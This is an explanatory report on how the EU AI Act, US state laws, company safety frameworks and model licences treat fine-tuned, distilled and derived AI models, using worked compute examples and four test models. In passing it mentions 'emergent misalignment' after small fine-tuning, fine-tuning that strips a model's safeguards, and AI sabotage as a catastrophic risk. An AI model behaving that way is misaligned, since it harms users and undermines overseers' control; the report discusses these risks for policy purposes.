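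The Commission expects a change of this size to alter the model so much that regulators and other companies need new documentation. The modifier will probably also have used a lot of new data, which is a reason to require a copyright policy and a training summary. If the original model has systemic risk, its provider could not reasonably have foreseen the effect of such a large change. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach the threshold now and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

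Hacker and Holweg would also treat some companies as providers even if they haven't modified a model. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, and they would extend this rule to general-purpose models by analogy. In their example, a firm called Prompt Company would become a provider if it offered its staff a tool named "PromptCompany-GPT", but not if it named the same tool "UnicornGPT". They argue that a company that puts its reputation behind a model should be responsible for it. The Commission's guidelines contain no such rule for modifiers, and the duty would probably achieve little, since a company could avoid it by choosing a different name.

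### How much training a third is

In the 6·P·D estimate of training compute, a modification that leaves the number of parameters unchanged has the same P as the original training, so the ratio depends only on the number of tokens, D:

$$\frac{6 \cdot P \cdot D_{\text{new}}}{6 \cdot P \cdot D_{\text{original}}} > \frac{1}{3} \quad\text{when}\quad D_{\text{new}} > \frac{D_{\text{original}}}{3}$$

Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, so another company would have to train it on more than 12 trillion additional tokens to become the provider of a new model. That is enough to train a model from scratch, since one example model in the guidelines, with 2.5 billion parameters, was trained on 12 trillion tokens in total.

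The modifier may not know how much compute was used to train the original model, for instance because the provider has kept the figure secret. If the modifier cannot estimate it either, the European Commission substitutes a fixed limit of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise.

| Original model | Original compute | Limit for the modifier | Tokens needed to reach it |
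|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.3 × 10²² FLOP | 12 trillion |
| 8 billion parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 12 trillion |
| 8 billion parameters, no systemic risk | unknown | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | about 700 billion |
| 70 billion parameters, no systemic risk | unknown | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | about 80 billion |

The fixed limit is usually much stricter, because most general-purpose models took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. A modifier therefore has good reason to estimate the original compute rather than claim it is unknown. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the table, a reasonable estimate raises the limit about 17-fold.

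In the April 2025 draft, the AI Office proposed fixed compute limits. For ordinary models the limit was a third of 10²² FLOP, which a model with 8 billion parameters reaches after training on about 70 billion tokens. The Commission switched to a ratio so that companies modifying large models would not reach the limit with less data than companies modifying small ones.

A model's size doesn't affect the ratio, but the amount of training it has already had does. Training on one trillion extra tokens would make a company the provider of a new model if the original was trained on 2 trillion, but not if it was trained on 36 trillion. As developers pre-train on more data, modifiers can do more before the rule applies to them.

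Two details of the counting rules also favour companies that modify models. For a model without systemic risk, a company counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights, so it can leave out the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The Commission does not explain whether successive modifications add up. If three companies in turn each add 20% of the original compute, the final model has had 60% more training compute than the original, but each company could argue that it stayed below the one-third threshold.

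### Applying the rules to test models A and B

Test models A and B are embedding models, each made from a decoder's weights. Alibaba made A from its own Qwen3-0.6B, so A belongs to that model's lifecycle no matter how much training Alibaba did to make it. Microsoft made B from Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, so the one-third rule applies to B.

Neither company came close to using a third of the original model's training compute. Alibaba used about 162 million text pairs in two rounds of training. The pairs would have to average about 74,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, to total 12 trillion tokens in a single pass. Microsoft used about 1.8 million examples. If Mistral AI's training compute is unknown, the fixed limit applies, and Microsoft would have needed about 800 billion tokens, or about 440,000 per example, to reach it.

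The practical difference is in the duties that apply to the added data. Under the lifecycle rule, Alibaba's copyright policy has to cover the data it added to make A, and it may also have to update its training summary. It has until August 2027 because it released both models before August 2025. Microsoft has neither duty for the data it used to make B, and Mistral AI does not have to describe data that another company added. If Microsoft had made A with the same data and weights, it would not have had these duties either.

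Test model B also shows a mismatch between the Commission's legal test and its indicator. Its decoder now returns only vectors and has lost much of its generality, although the change took very little compute. Test model D, the CV-screening classifier, is a more extreme case. The software firm took a model that could attempt almost any written task and limited it to two possible outputs, which is surely a significant change in generality.

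This mismatch probably does no harm in D's case. The AI Office used an example in its draft to show that a modifier does not take on duties for general-purpose models if the modified model is no longer general-purpose. The final text omits the example, but the same conclusion follows from the definition of a general-purpose model.

### Fine-tuning through an API

It can be unclear who modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through an AI company's API. The customer uploads examples, but the company trains the model on its own computers and keeps the new weights. The European Commission wants regulators to decide such cases individually and says control over the weights may be an important factor. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that an AI Office FAQ also lists the degree of modification and who has operational control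 as factors.

A model fine-tuned this way may therefore still belong to the original provider's lifecycle, even if the customer chose all the new data. If the customer had downloaded the weights and done the same training itself, the one-third rule would apply. Keeping the model in the original provider's lifecycle seems reasonable for duties such as protecting the weights, which only the company that holds them can carry out. It makes less sense for the copyright policy, because the customer knows more about where the new data came from.

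### What a modifier must do

A company that becomes the provider of a modified model has the usual duties, but most of them cover only its own changes. Its technical documentation describes the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary cover the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it also needs a representative there. For example, a company that trains Qwen3 on more than 12 trillion additional tokens must document those tokens but not the 36 trillion Alibaba originally used.

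A company whose modification falls below the threshold usually has no duties for the model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* gives the example of a company that modestly fine-tunes a model it uses through an API. The company remains only the provider of an AI system, and the original provider keeps the duties for the model.

The exception is a modifier that becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. The modified model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities like the original, so the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties. In its draft, the AI Office expected the modifier to assess the whole modified model anew, using any available information about the original.

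### Compute inherited from another company

Under the draft, a modifier would also have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if its modification pushed the model's total compute above 10²⁵ FLOP and it knew, or should have known, the original compute. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would have assessed such a model's systemic risks before. Hacker and Holweg supported this rule because it would stop companies from avoiding the duties by splitting development between them.

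The final guidelines no longer contain this rule. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a second company modifies it using 2.5 × 10²⁴ more. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, above the threshold, but the second company used only 31% as much compute as the first, so by the Commission's indicator it is not the provider of a new model.

If the second company adds 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead, it uses 37.5% of the original model's training compute and becomes a provider. It must also count the compute used to train the original model, so its total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The gap exists only when the original model was trained with between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Even then, the Commission could argue that the systemic risk had changed significantly.

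*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that President Biden's 2023 order on AI did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its compute threshold. California's SB 53 counts it when a company keeps training its own model, but is less clear about fine-tuning by others.

If a third party had to count the original training run as its own, anyone who fine-tuned an open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have trained a frontier model, even if they used only a few hundred examples and a single computer. The definition of a frontier developer suggests that the third party doesn't have to count that run, because the definition depends on how much compute a company itself has used or intends to use. That reading is more sensible, but it leaves a gap. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵, the model may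 be a frontier model although neither company is a frontier developer. The same question arises in New York.

### Distilled models

Distillation fits these rules badly, because a student model need not contain any of its teacher's weights. A company that trains a student from scratch on another model's answers has developed a new model rather than modified an existing one, and the ordinary tests for general-purpose models apply to the student.

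A company that trains an existing model, such as Qwen3-8B, to imitate a much larger one has modified the existing model. The one-third rule therefore applies to the compute used for this training as a share of the compute originally used to train Qwen3-8B. The larger model's training compute doesn't count. When a provider distils its own model, the new model may be part of the original's lifecycle, because the European Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make one model hard to separate from the next. But the Commission doesn't discuss student models that had their own large pre-training run.

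Hacker and Holweg propose that a model distilled from one above a compute threshold should count as having the required generality and capabilities, unless there is evidence that it does not. This would stop a company from using a small compute figure to hide a capable model. However, developers of very small distilled models would often have to prove that their models are weak.

New York has dropped its separate clause for distilled models, so a distilled model now counts as a frontier model there only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. Almost no small distilled model will reach that figure, regardless of what it learned from its teacher model.

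### Small changes with large effects

The strongest evidence against a compute threshold is that even minimal fine-tuning can make a model behave in significantly different and unexpected ways. Hacker and Holweg cite research on this effect, called "emergent misalignment", and conclude that a small dataset does not guarantee a small change. They discuss the April 2025 draft, but describe its limit as a third of the compute used for the original model, which is close to the rule the Commission later adopted.

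*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) proposes that developers document such shifts and includes a sample report on a fine-tuned model. The share of cases in which the model recommended urgent medical care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%, and an intervention at a single layer brought it back to 22.6%. A shift like this could matter a lot to patients, but the one-third rule would not cover it unless the fine-tuning was also very large.

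Some changes, such as quantisation, use no training compute or data and so can never reach the compute threshold, although quantisation may make a model worse at some tasks. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, add that giving a model new skills or knowledge is much harder than removing them. If safeguards are also much easier to remove than to add, a compute threshold is least useful for catching their removal, which is the change regulators should worry about most.

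In its draft, the AI Office assumed that no modification by another company significantly changed systemic risk "as of today". Research on fine-tuning makes such a strong assumption hard to defend as a general rule.

The case for the threshold is mainly practical. A company can estimate its compute before it starts, whereas a risk assessment takes expertise that many small firms lack. For most models, treating the company as a provider would also do little to prevent the model from behaving badly, because a provider's duties concern documentation and copyright. Missing a risky modification matters more for models with systemic risk, because their providers have to test them and reduce the risks. The threshold for these models is at least 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is far more compute than a company would need to weaken a model's safeguards.

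### Adding a check on consequences

Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the compute threshold and adding "consequence scanning", a short, structured review of what could go wrong because of the modification. Either test could make a company a provider. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would usually raise no concern, but fine-tuning on hate speech or heavily biased data would make the company a provider even if it used very little compute.

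They would apply the review even to changes that don't alter the weights, such as new standing instructions or a connection to a document archive. Connecting an ordinary company's archive would usually be harmless, but connecting a nuclear regulator's might not be. By contrast, Pacchiardi and colleagues hold that better prompts and added tools do not modify the underlying model, even if they improve its performance. Their view fits the AI Act's distinction between models and systems better, and other rules already apply to risky systems.

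The main weakness of consequence scanning is that the company does the review itself and has an interest in finding nothing. Two firms could also reach different conclusions about the same dataset. But the review would at least make a company think about the effects of its fine-tuning, which the Commission's indicator does not require when the fine-tuning uses less than a third of the original model's training compute.

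### Measuring the change in behaviour

Another option is to test the original and modified models and compare the results. The AI Act already defines "substantial modification" for high-risk systems as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues find this definition of little help for general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose. Their study, written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre but not representing the Commission's position, instead proposes two direct measures of behaviour.

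Their preferred measure compares capability profiles. Evaluators score each model in four areas, which *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* lists as attention and scanning, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. The distance between the two models is the sum of the absolute differences:

$$d(C_o, C_a) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|$$

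Here C_o and C_a are the scores of the original and altered models. If fine-tuning raises all four scores by half a point, the distance is 2. If it raises one score by 1.5 points and leaves the others unchanged, the distance is 1.5. Using only the largest difference would reverse the order, giving 0.5 for the first change and 1.5 for the second. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it includes every area and successive changes in the same direction add up, which would help when a chain of companies each make a modest change.

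The other measure compares the models' answers question by question. Two models can have the same overall score but make different mistakes, so the method looks at how often they agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the observed agreement, and c_exp is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracy. If both models answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and always choose one answer, c_exp is about 65%. If they agree on 95% of questions, κ is 0.86, so the modification changed little. If they agree on only 70%, κ is 0.13, and they behave almost like unrelated models despite their equal scores.

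Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can do. But a profile could miss changes that worry critics of the compute threshold. For example, a modified model may recommend urgent care less often even though its medical knowledge is unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same, and suggest adding a profile of tendencies in future work.

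Neither measure works well for test models A and B. An embedding model does not answer questions, so evaluators have no answers to compare with those of the decoder it came from. They could conclude without a formula that its behaviour has changed completely.

Testing every modified model would also cost a lot, so the study considers cheaper indicators, such as the compute, money and amount of data used for the modification. Compute alone is hard to interpret because some methods achieve more with less. LoRA, the technique Microsoft used for B, needs less compute than retraining all the weights. The study therefore proposes that regulators examine the most common methods separately. For quantisation, researchers would compress several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight, measure how much their profiles changed, and check whether the number of bits predicts the change. If it does, regulators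 could set a limit in bits.

Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for any of their measures, because they consider that a policy choice and lack the data to predict how many models would meet each threshold. The European Commission (2025) says the series of studies that includes theirs informed the guidelines. The Commission nevertheless chose a single compute ratio for every kind of training, without the method-by-method experiments they recommend.

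## Company safety policies, terms of use and licences

AI companies also decide which models their own rules cover. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have each published a safety framework, which describes when the company tests a model for catastrophic risks and what it does if the model is dangerous. These frameworks concentrate on each company's most capable models. The contracts that govern what customers may do with a model can apply much more widely, in some cases to a small classifier that contains none of that model's weights.

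### What triggers an assessment

The four frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (last updated April 2026).

| Company | What triggers an assessment | Smaller or derived models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | a report every three to six months on all publicly deployed models, and a separate analysis of any "significantly more capable" one | no specific rule |
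| OpenAI | a deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that existing safeguards don't address | covers distilled models whose capabilities rise unexpectedly |
| Google | the "first external deployment of a new frontier AI model" | may check models "not on the frontier" |
| Meta | the release of a new frontier model, or an update that materially increases relevant capabilities | minor modifications inherit the original's risk rating |

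Anthropic's wording is the broadest. Its policy does not define "model", so read literally it would cover an embedding model or a small classifier if Anthropic offered one to the public. The reports would probably cover such a model only briefly, because they deal with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or sabotage by an AI system. Anthropic can also analyse similar models as a group.

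Anthropic applies a stricter condition to models it uses only internally. It includes them in a report if they could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this covers any model that does large-scale research fully autonomously. Under a 2024 version of the policy, Anthropic repeated its full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computation) or after six months of improvements following pre-training. The current version relies on regular reports and on Anthropic's judgment of which models are significantly more capable.

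OpenAI's policy ties assessment to deployment, so a new kind of deployment can require a second assessment of the same weights. Its examples include enabling fine-tuning and releasing the weights of a model that customers could previously use only through OpenAI's service. The thresholds describe abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They don't take training compute into account. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, for instance, if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

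Google defines a frontier model as one that is trained on a large data set, displays "significant generality", can perform "a wide range of distinctive tasks" and has high-impact capabilities. The AI Act also uses the first quoted phrase, and California's SB 53 uses the second. Companies and lawmakers have borrowed from each other, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, points out that company frameworks served as a foundation for both laws. Google adds its own condition that the model's general abilities come near or exceed those of other Google models, so a model can stop being a frontier model when Google builds a much better one.

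Meta's framework covers only a "highly capable general-purpose generative AI model" that Meta is developing for deployment. Meta must also have either trained the model with at least 10²⁶ operations or judged it likely to be especially capable in an area of catastrophic risk. "Especially capable" means more capable than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models anywhere, or at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards. The word "generative" excludes embedding models and classifiers with label heads, however much compute was used to train them.

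### Models made from an assessed model

Companies often release several smaller or specialised versions of a large model, and testing each one fully would take a lot of work. Under a footnote in OpenAI's safety policy, models that the company distils, fine-tunes or quantises from one that did not reach the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that their capabilities have increased significantly.

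The exemption looks reasonable for misuse, even though fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. OpenAI measures the original model's dangerous capabilities on a version that almost never refuses, and it also fine-tunes the model for the test if it plans to release the weights. If that version can't help someone build a weapon, a derived model that has only lost its refusals probably can't either.

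OpenAI's exception refers only to capability, so it gives weaker protection against a model that behaves badly without being told to. If a small amount of fine-tuning caused emergent misalignment in a derived model, that would not clearly bring the model back into the framework.

The footnote also doesn't cover models derived from an original that did reach the High threshold. They fall under OpenAI's general rule, which depends on whether the model could plausibly reach a threshold and whether an existing report on safeguards already covers the risk. A small distilled model that runs behind the same filters as the original might not need a new report. If OpenAI published the small model's weights, users could run it without those filters, and the existing report would no longer cover the risk.

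Google treats different versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same "foundational training run". The European Commission's lifecycle rule is similar, but the Commission uses it to decide which documents a provider must keep, while Google uses its own rule to decide when to test again. A later version needs a full assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if the improvement could undermine Google's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. To compare versions, Google looks at their origin, size, type of input and output, and benchmark scores.

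If Google turned one of its frontier models into an embedding model, the result would not need a new assessment. If it counted as a version of the original, it would be exempt because it had lost abilities. If it counted as a separate model, it would not be general enough to meet Google's definition of a frontier model. Google could still choose to check it, as it can with any model outside the frontier.

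Meta presumes that minor modifications "that increase capabilities" in dangerous areas have the same risk rating as the original model, and it applies at least equivalent safeguards to them. Its examples are fine-tuning, tools and scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and act in several steps). Meta does not say how it treats modifications that reduce those capabilities, such as replacing the model's output head with a two-label one. Larger changes need a new report, for example adding a new type of input or using substantially more compute than for the last reported version.

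When it is unclear whether a model is covered, the company decides. OpenAI gives the final say to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. Anthropic leaves interpretation of its policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of it.

### Classifiers as safeguards

Embedding models and reward models do not appear in any of the four companies' scope rules. The frameworks include classifiers as protection for other models. Anthropic's plans for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons include "classifier guards" at least as robust as its first ones. Meta uses classifiers to detect inputs that try to hijack a model.

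A classifier in this role is tested for how well it works as a safeguard, usually together with the model behind it. OpenAI's reports on safeguards must detail how effective each safeguard is. Meta gives an example of the standard it might apply to a model above its lowest risk rating. On BioTIER, a set of questions about biological weapons, the model would have to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical attack methods. Meta can reach these figures through safety training, separate filters or both, so the result doesn't necessarily measure how well any one classifier works.

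A company can use a model as a safeguard and also assess that same model. In a 2024 plan, Anthropic (2026) described using a simpler chat model, such as Claude 3 Haiku, to scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both were public models that Anthropic's policy covered in their own right. The current policy would cover a classifier built to do the same scanning inside the company only if it posed unusually large risks, which is hard to imagine for a model that returns a score.

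The frameworks also cover only extreme harms. OpenAI counts only events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A classifier that unfairly rejects job applicants would fall far below that threshold, even if it affected a great many people. Anthropic deals with less extreme harms through its usage policy and other work. A framework binds only the company that wrote it, so the software firm that built test model D, the CV-screening classifier, has no duties under the framework of whoever trained the original chat model. The firm does have to follow that model's licence.

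### Training on another model's outputs

Commercial terms can apply even when a customer never receives any weights. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) barred customers from using a model's outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. Customers could still use outputs to fine-tune the models OpenAI offered as part of its service. They could also use them to build models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", such as embeddings or classifiers, as long as they did not distribute these or make them commercially available to third parties.

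A version of OpenAI's Business Terms online in June 2026 still included the exception for embeddings and classifiers. OpenAI's Services Agreement instead bars the development of competing models "except for a Permitted Exception". A business customer therefore has to check which contract applies and how it defines the exception.

Under the 2023 wording, whether a model qualifies depends on its purpose and who can use it, not on its architecture. A Qwen3 reranker keeps the head that predicts tokens, but its main purpose is to organise search results, so a similar model trained on OpenAI's outputs could qualify. A generative guard model might qualify too, because it writes text only to classify other text. Under the generative AI laws, by contrast, the status of these models is uncertain because they can still write text.

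The condition on distribution matters for test model B, Microsoft's embedding model. OpenAI's models generated 500,000 of its training examples, and anyone can download the model. An ordinary customer who built it under the 2023 terms could have used it internally, but the exception would no longer have covered it if they published it. The customer would then have had to argue that the model didn't compete with OpenAI, which sells access to its own embedding models. Microsoft has separate agreements with OpenAI, so the standard terms may not have applied to it.

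Whether test model D meets the exception depends on how the software firm uses it. The firm might ask one of OpenAI's chat models to label past job applications, then train D on those labels. If it uses D only to hire its own staff, D meets the exception. If it sells the same weights to other employers, D doesn't, although a tool that sorts CVs may not compete with OpenAI's products anyway. The clause itself doesn't define "compete", and OpenAI's product range has grown a great deal since 2023, so the ban may now cover more than it did when OpenAI wrote it.

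### Licences for open weights

Companies that publish weights can attach conditions to whatever people make from them. Google's 2024 terms for its first open-weight Gemma models defined "model derivatives" to include modified versions of Gemma and other models trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly, even if those models shared no weights with Gemma. Anyone who distributed a derivative had to pass on Google's restrictions on use.

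This is close to the opposite of the European Commission's approach, which treats a student model trained from scratch as a new model. Under Google's 2024 terms, the same student could be a derivative of its teacher, but only if it performs similarly. A two-label classifier trained only on Gemma's answers doesn't perform much like Gemma, but one made from Gemma's weights is a modified version regardless of what it does.

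Under Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, also from 2024, anyone who distributes an AI model created or improved using Llama 3.1 or its outputs must begin that model's name with "Llama". The rule has no exception for models that can't write text. For example, the reward model made by replacing the head of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can only return a score, but its name would still have to begin with "Llama" if its developer published it.

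The Llama 3.1 licence also requires companies to ask for separate permission if they had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. The European Commission does not accept licences with such a condition as open source, so Meta could not rely on the AI Act's open-source exemptions for a model released under this licence.

Meta's earlier licence for Llama 2 barred people from using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model, but did not define "large language model". The ban would not have covered improving an embedding model under the US executive order's later definition, but might have under the ISO/IEC draft's. Meta dropped the ban in the Llama 3.1 licence and relied on the naming rule.

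These conditions apply to particular releases, so a developer has to read the licence that came with the weights it used. A company can publish its next model under a different licence, or not publish the weights. Apache 2.0, the licence for Qwen3, is much less restrictive. People who distribute a modified version mainly have to include the licence, keep existing notices and state that they changed the files. If the software firm started from Qwen3-8B, it could give test model D any name and sell it to anyone.

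### Narrow safety duties, broad licences

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give reasons for keeping their safety frameworks narrow. OpenAI believes that only a limited number of AI capabilities could create new risks of severe harm, and it sets a high bar so that the worst risks get enough attention. It also releases models more often than before, which makes it harder to test each one at length. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on its most central measures rather than expand to cover every obligation. Google cites proportionality and the need to balance safety with innovation.

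The terms and licences don't come with comparable explanations, but the commercial motive is fairly easy to infer. Training a frontier model is expensive, and a competitor can cheaply copy some of its abilities by training on its outputs. A naming rule gives the original developer publicity. Companies also have more reason to keep definitions narrow in safety frameworks, where each added model means more work for their own staff, than in licences, where a broad definition mostly creates work for other people.

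That doesn't make the difference hypocritical, because a small distilled model may be good enough to take customers from the original without being able to help anyone make a weapon. This argument becomes less convincing as distillation improves, since a student model that can replace its teacher for most paying customers may also have learned some of the teacher's dangerous abilities. OpenAI allows for this by covering distilled models with unexpected gains in capability, but the rule has no effect until someone notices the gain.

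### Who can enforce the documents

The owner of a model can enforce its own terms. OpenAI, for example, can cut off a customer that breaks them or sue for breach of contract. Its position is weaker against someone who never agreed to the terms, such as a developer who finds a customer's published outputs online and trains on them. Owners of open-weight models can't take back files that people have already downloaded. Whether copyright protects model weights is also unsettled, which matters when the owner has no contract with the person using them.

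Customers and the public generally have no equivalent way to enforce a voluntary safety framework, and the company that wrote it can change it. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic has amended the policy four times since. Under its previous framework, Meta was to stop developing a model that reached the critical risk threshold. The April 2026 version allows development to continue with sufficient safeguards.

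SB 53 makes part of this binding by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company chooses which document serves as that framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI designates it as its SB 53 framework and as a public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code of Practice, which CIO Dive reports OpenAI signed in summer 2025. Anthropic also uses separate documents to address SB 53's requirements, though its voluntary policy may also serve some legal purposes.

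| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to severe risks | compliance with California and EU rules |
| Models covered | any deployment that might reach a new capability threshold | frontier models under SB 53 and EU models with systemic risk |
| Depends on legal compute thresholds? | no | yes |
| Scale of harm | thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident |
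| Manipulation of people | removed in 2025 | included, with methods still exploratory |

The legal document covers less extreme harms and an additional type of risk, but it applies to a class of models that the law defines mainly by compute. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements.

This division matters most for a small distilled model that turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI's voluntary framework covers such a model if its capabilities have risen unexpectedly. But if its own training took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, it is not a frontier model under SB 53, so California could not rely on OpenAI's legal framework to demand an assessment. EU law is less clear, because the Commission may treat a distilled version as part of the original model's lifecycle.

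For the EU, OpenAI names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of its systemic-risk models, so the AI Office knows which company is responsible. OpenAI will decide at least every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code.

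## Rules on AI systems that apply whatever model is inside

A model that meets none of the legal definitions of a model can still be regulated as part of an AI system. The EU AI Act covers both providers of AI systems and providers of general-purpose AI models, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Test model D, the CV-screening classifier, is not a general-purpose model, but the recruitment product built around it is an AI system, and the Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use. From December 2027, the firm that sells such a product will have to test and document it, whether it runs on a former chat model or a much simpler kind of machine learning.

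### What counts as an AI system

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". It lists four kinds of output: predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. A system can therefore qualify without writing anything. A score for a job applicant is a prediction or a recommendation. An embedding vector on its own is harder to classify, but a search tool that uses vectors to suggest documents clearly makes recommendations.

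The word "infers" keeps ordinary software out of the definition. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on this definition leave out basic data processing, such as sorting a spreadsheet, as well as some established optimisation methods, classical heuristics and very simple predictions, such as using a past average as a forecast. A filter that rejects every applicant without a driving licence is therefore probably not an AI system, although it can exclude people as effectively as a classifier.

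A system can count as an AI system without machine learning. The European Commission includes expert systems, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that human experts have encoded. The difference between an expert system and a long list of fixed rules is not obvious, but this doesn't affect the four test models, which all learned from data. Almost any product built around them is therefore an AI system.

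### High-risk uses

Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. When the Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or is itself such a product. Under Article 6(2), a system is also high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the specific uses listed count. For example, software that answers new employees' questions about company policies is used in employment, but it is not high-risk because that use is not listed.

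Classification depends on the intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat high-risk uses as intended if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. Terms of service that forbid use in recruitment are not enough if the provider's advertisements show recruiters using the product.

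This rule applies to systems, and a developer that publishes only a file of weights has supplied a model. If the developer added a note suggesting that people use the model to match CVs with vacancies, that would probably not make it the provider of a high-risk system.

The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. The Commission scheduled the final version for the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). These guidelines, like those on general-purpose models, will not be binding.

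### Ranking job applicants

Annex III covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular to place targeted job advertisements, analyse and filter applications, or evaluate candidates. The European Commission reads this broadly to include systems that appreciably influence the process, for instance by drawing up a shortlist, even if they don't decide who gets the job.

| What the system does | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
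|---|---|---|
| compares CVs with a job description and ranks the candidates | yes | recruiters use the ranking as a primary input |
| searches online profiles and produces a shortlist | yes | it filters candidates |
| scores applicants' answers in an online test | yes | the score affects who gets an interview |
| organises information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search | no | it has a limited function and no material effect on selection |
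| checks an applicant's bar membership against the official register | no | it only confirms a fact |
| ranks vacancies for a jobseeker, who alone sees the results | no | the jobseeker controls it, outside the recruitment process |

Test model D is an easy case. Having a recruiter review every label would not change the result. In the Commission's view, human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway.

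The table also shows that whether a system is high-risk depends little on the model inside it. The same embedding model could rank candidates for a recruiter and vacancies for a jobseeker, since both tasks compare CVs with job descriptions, but only the recruiter's tool is high-risk.

The searchable database example is harder to apply. Modern search engines rank their results, so a recruiter who searches a CV database for an experienced accountant gets a ranked list of people. The Commission exempts the database because the database only organises information, but elsewhere in the draft it says that scoring or ranking data usually goes beyond a procedural task. A provider that adds good semantic search to such a database could easily lose the exemption.

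### The exemptions and their limits

A system with a use listed in Annex III is exempt if it does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

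The Commission interprets all four exceptions narrowly because they limit rules that protect fundamental rights. For example, sorting school applications by the grade applied for is a procedural task, but labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" is not, because the label involves a judgment that may affect the decision.

Preparatory tasks, such as indexing, searching and linking files, take place before the assessment. The Commission distinguishes giving general information from evaluating the case. A tool that shows an official the legal provisions relevant to benefit claims can be preparatory, but one that recommends whether to grant a particular claim cannot.

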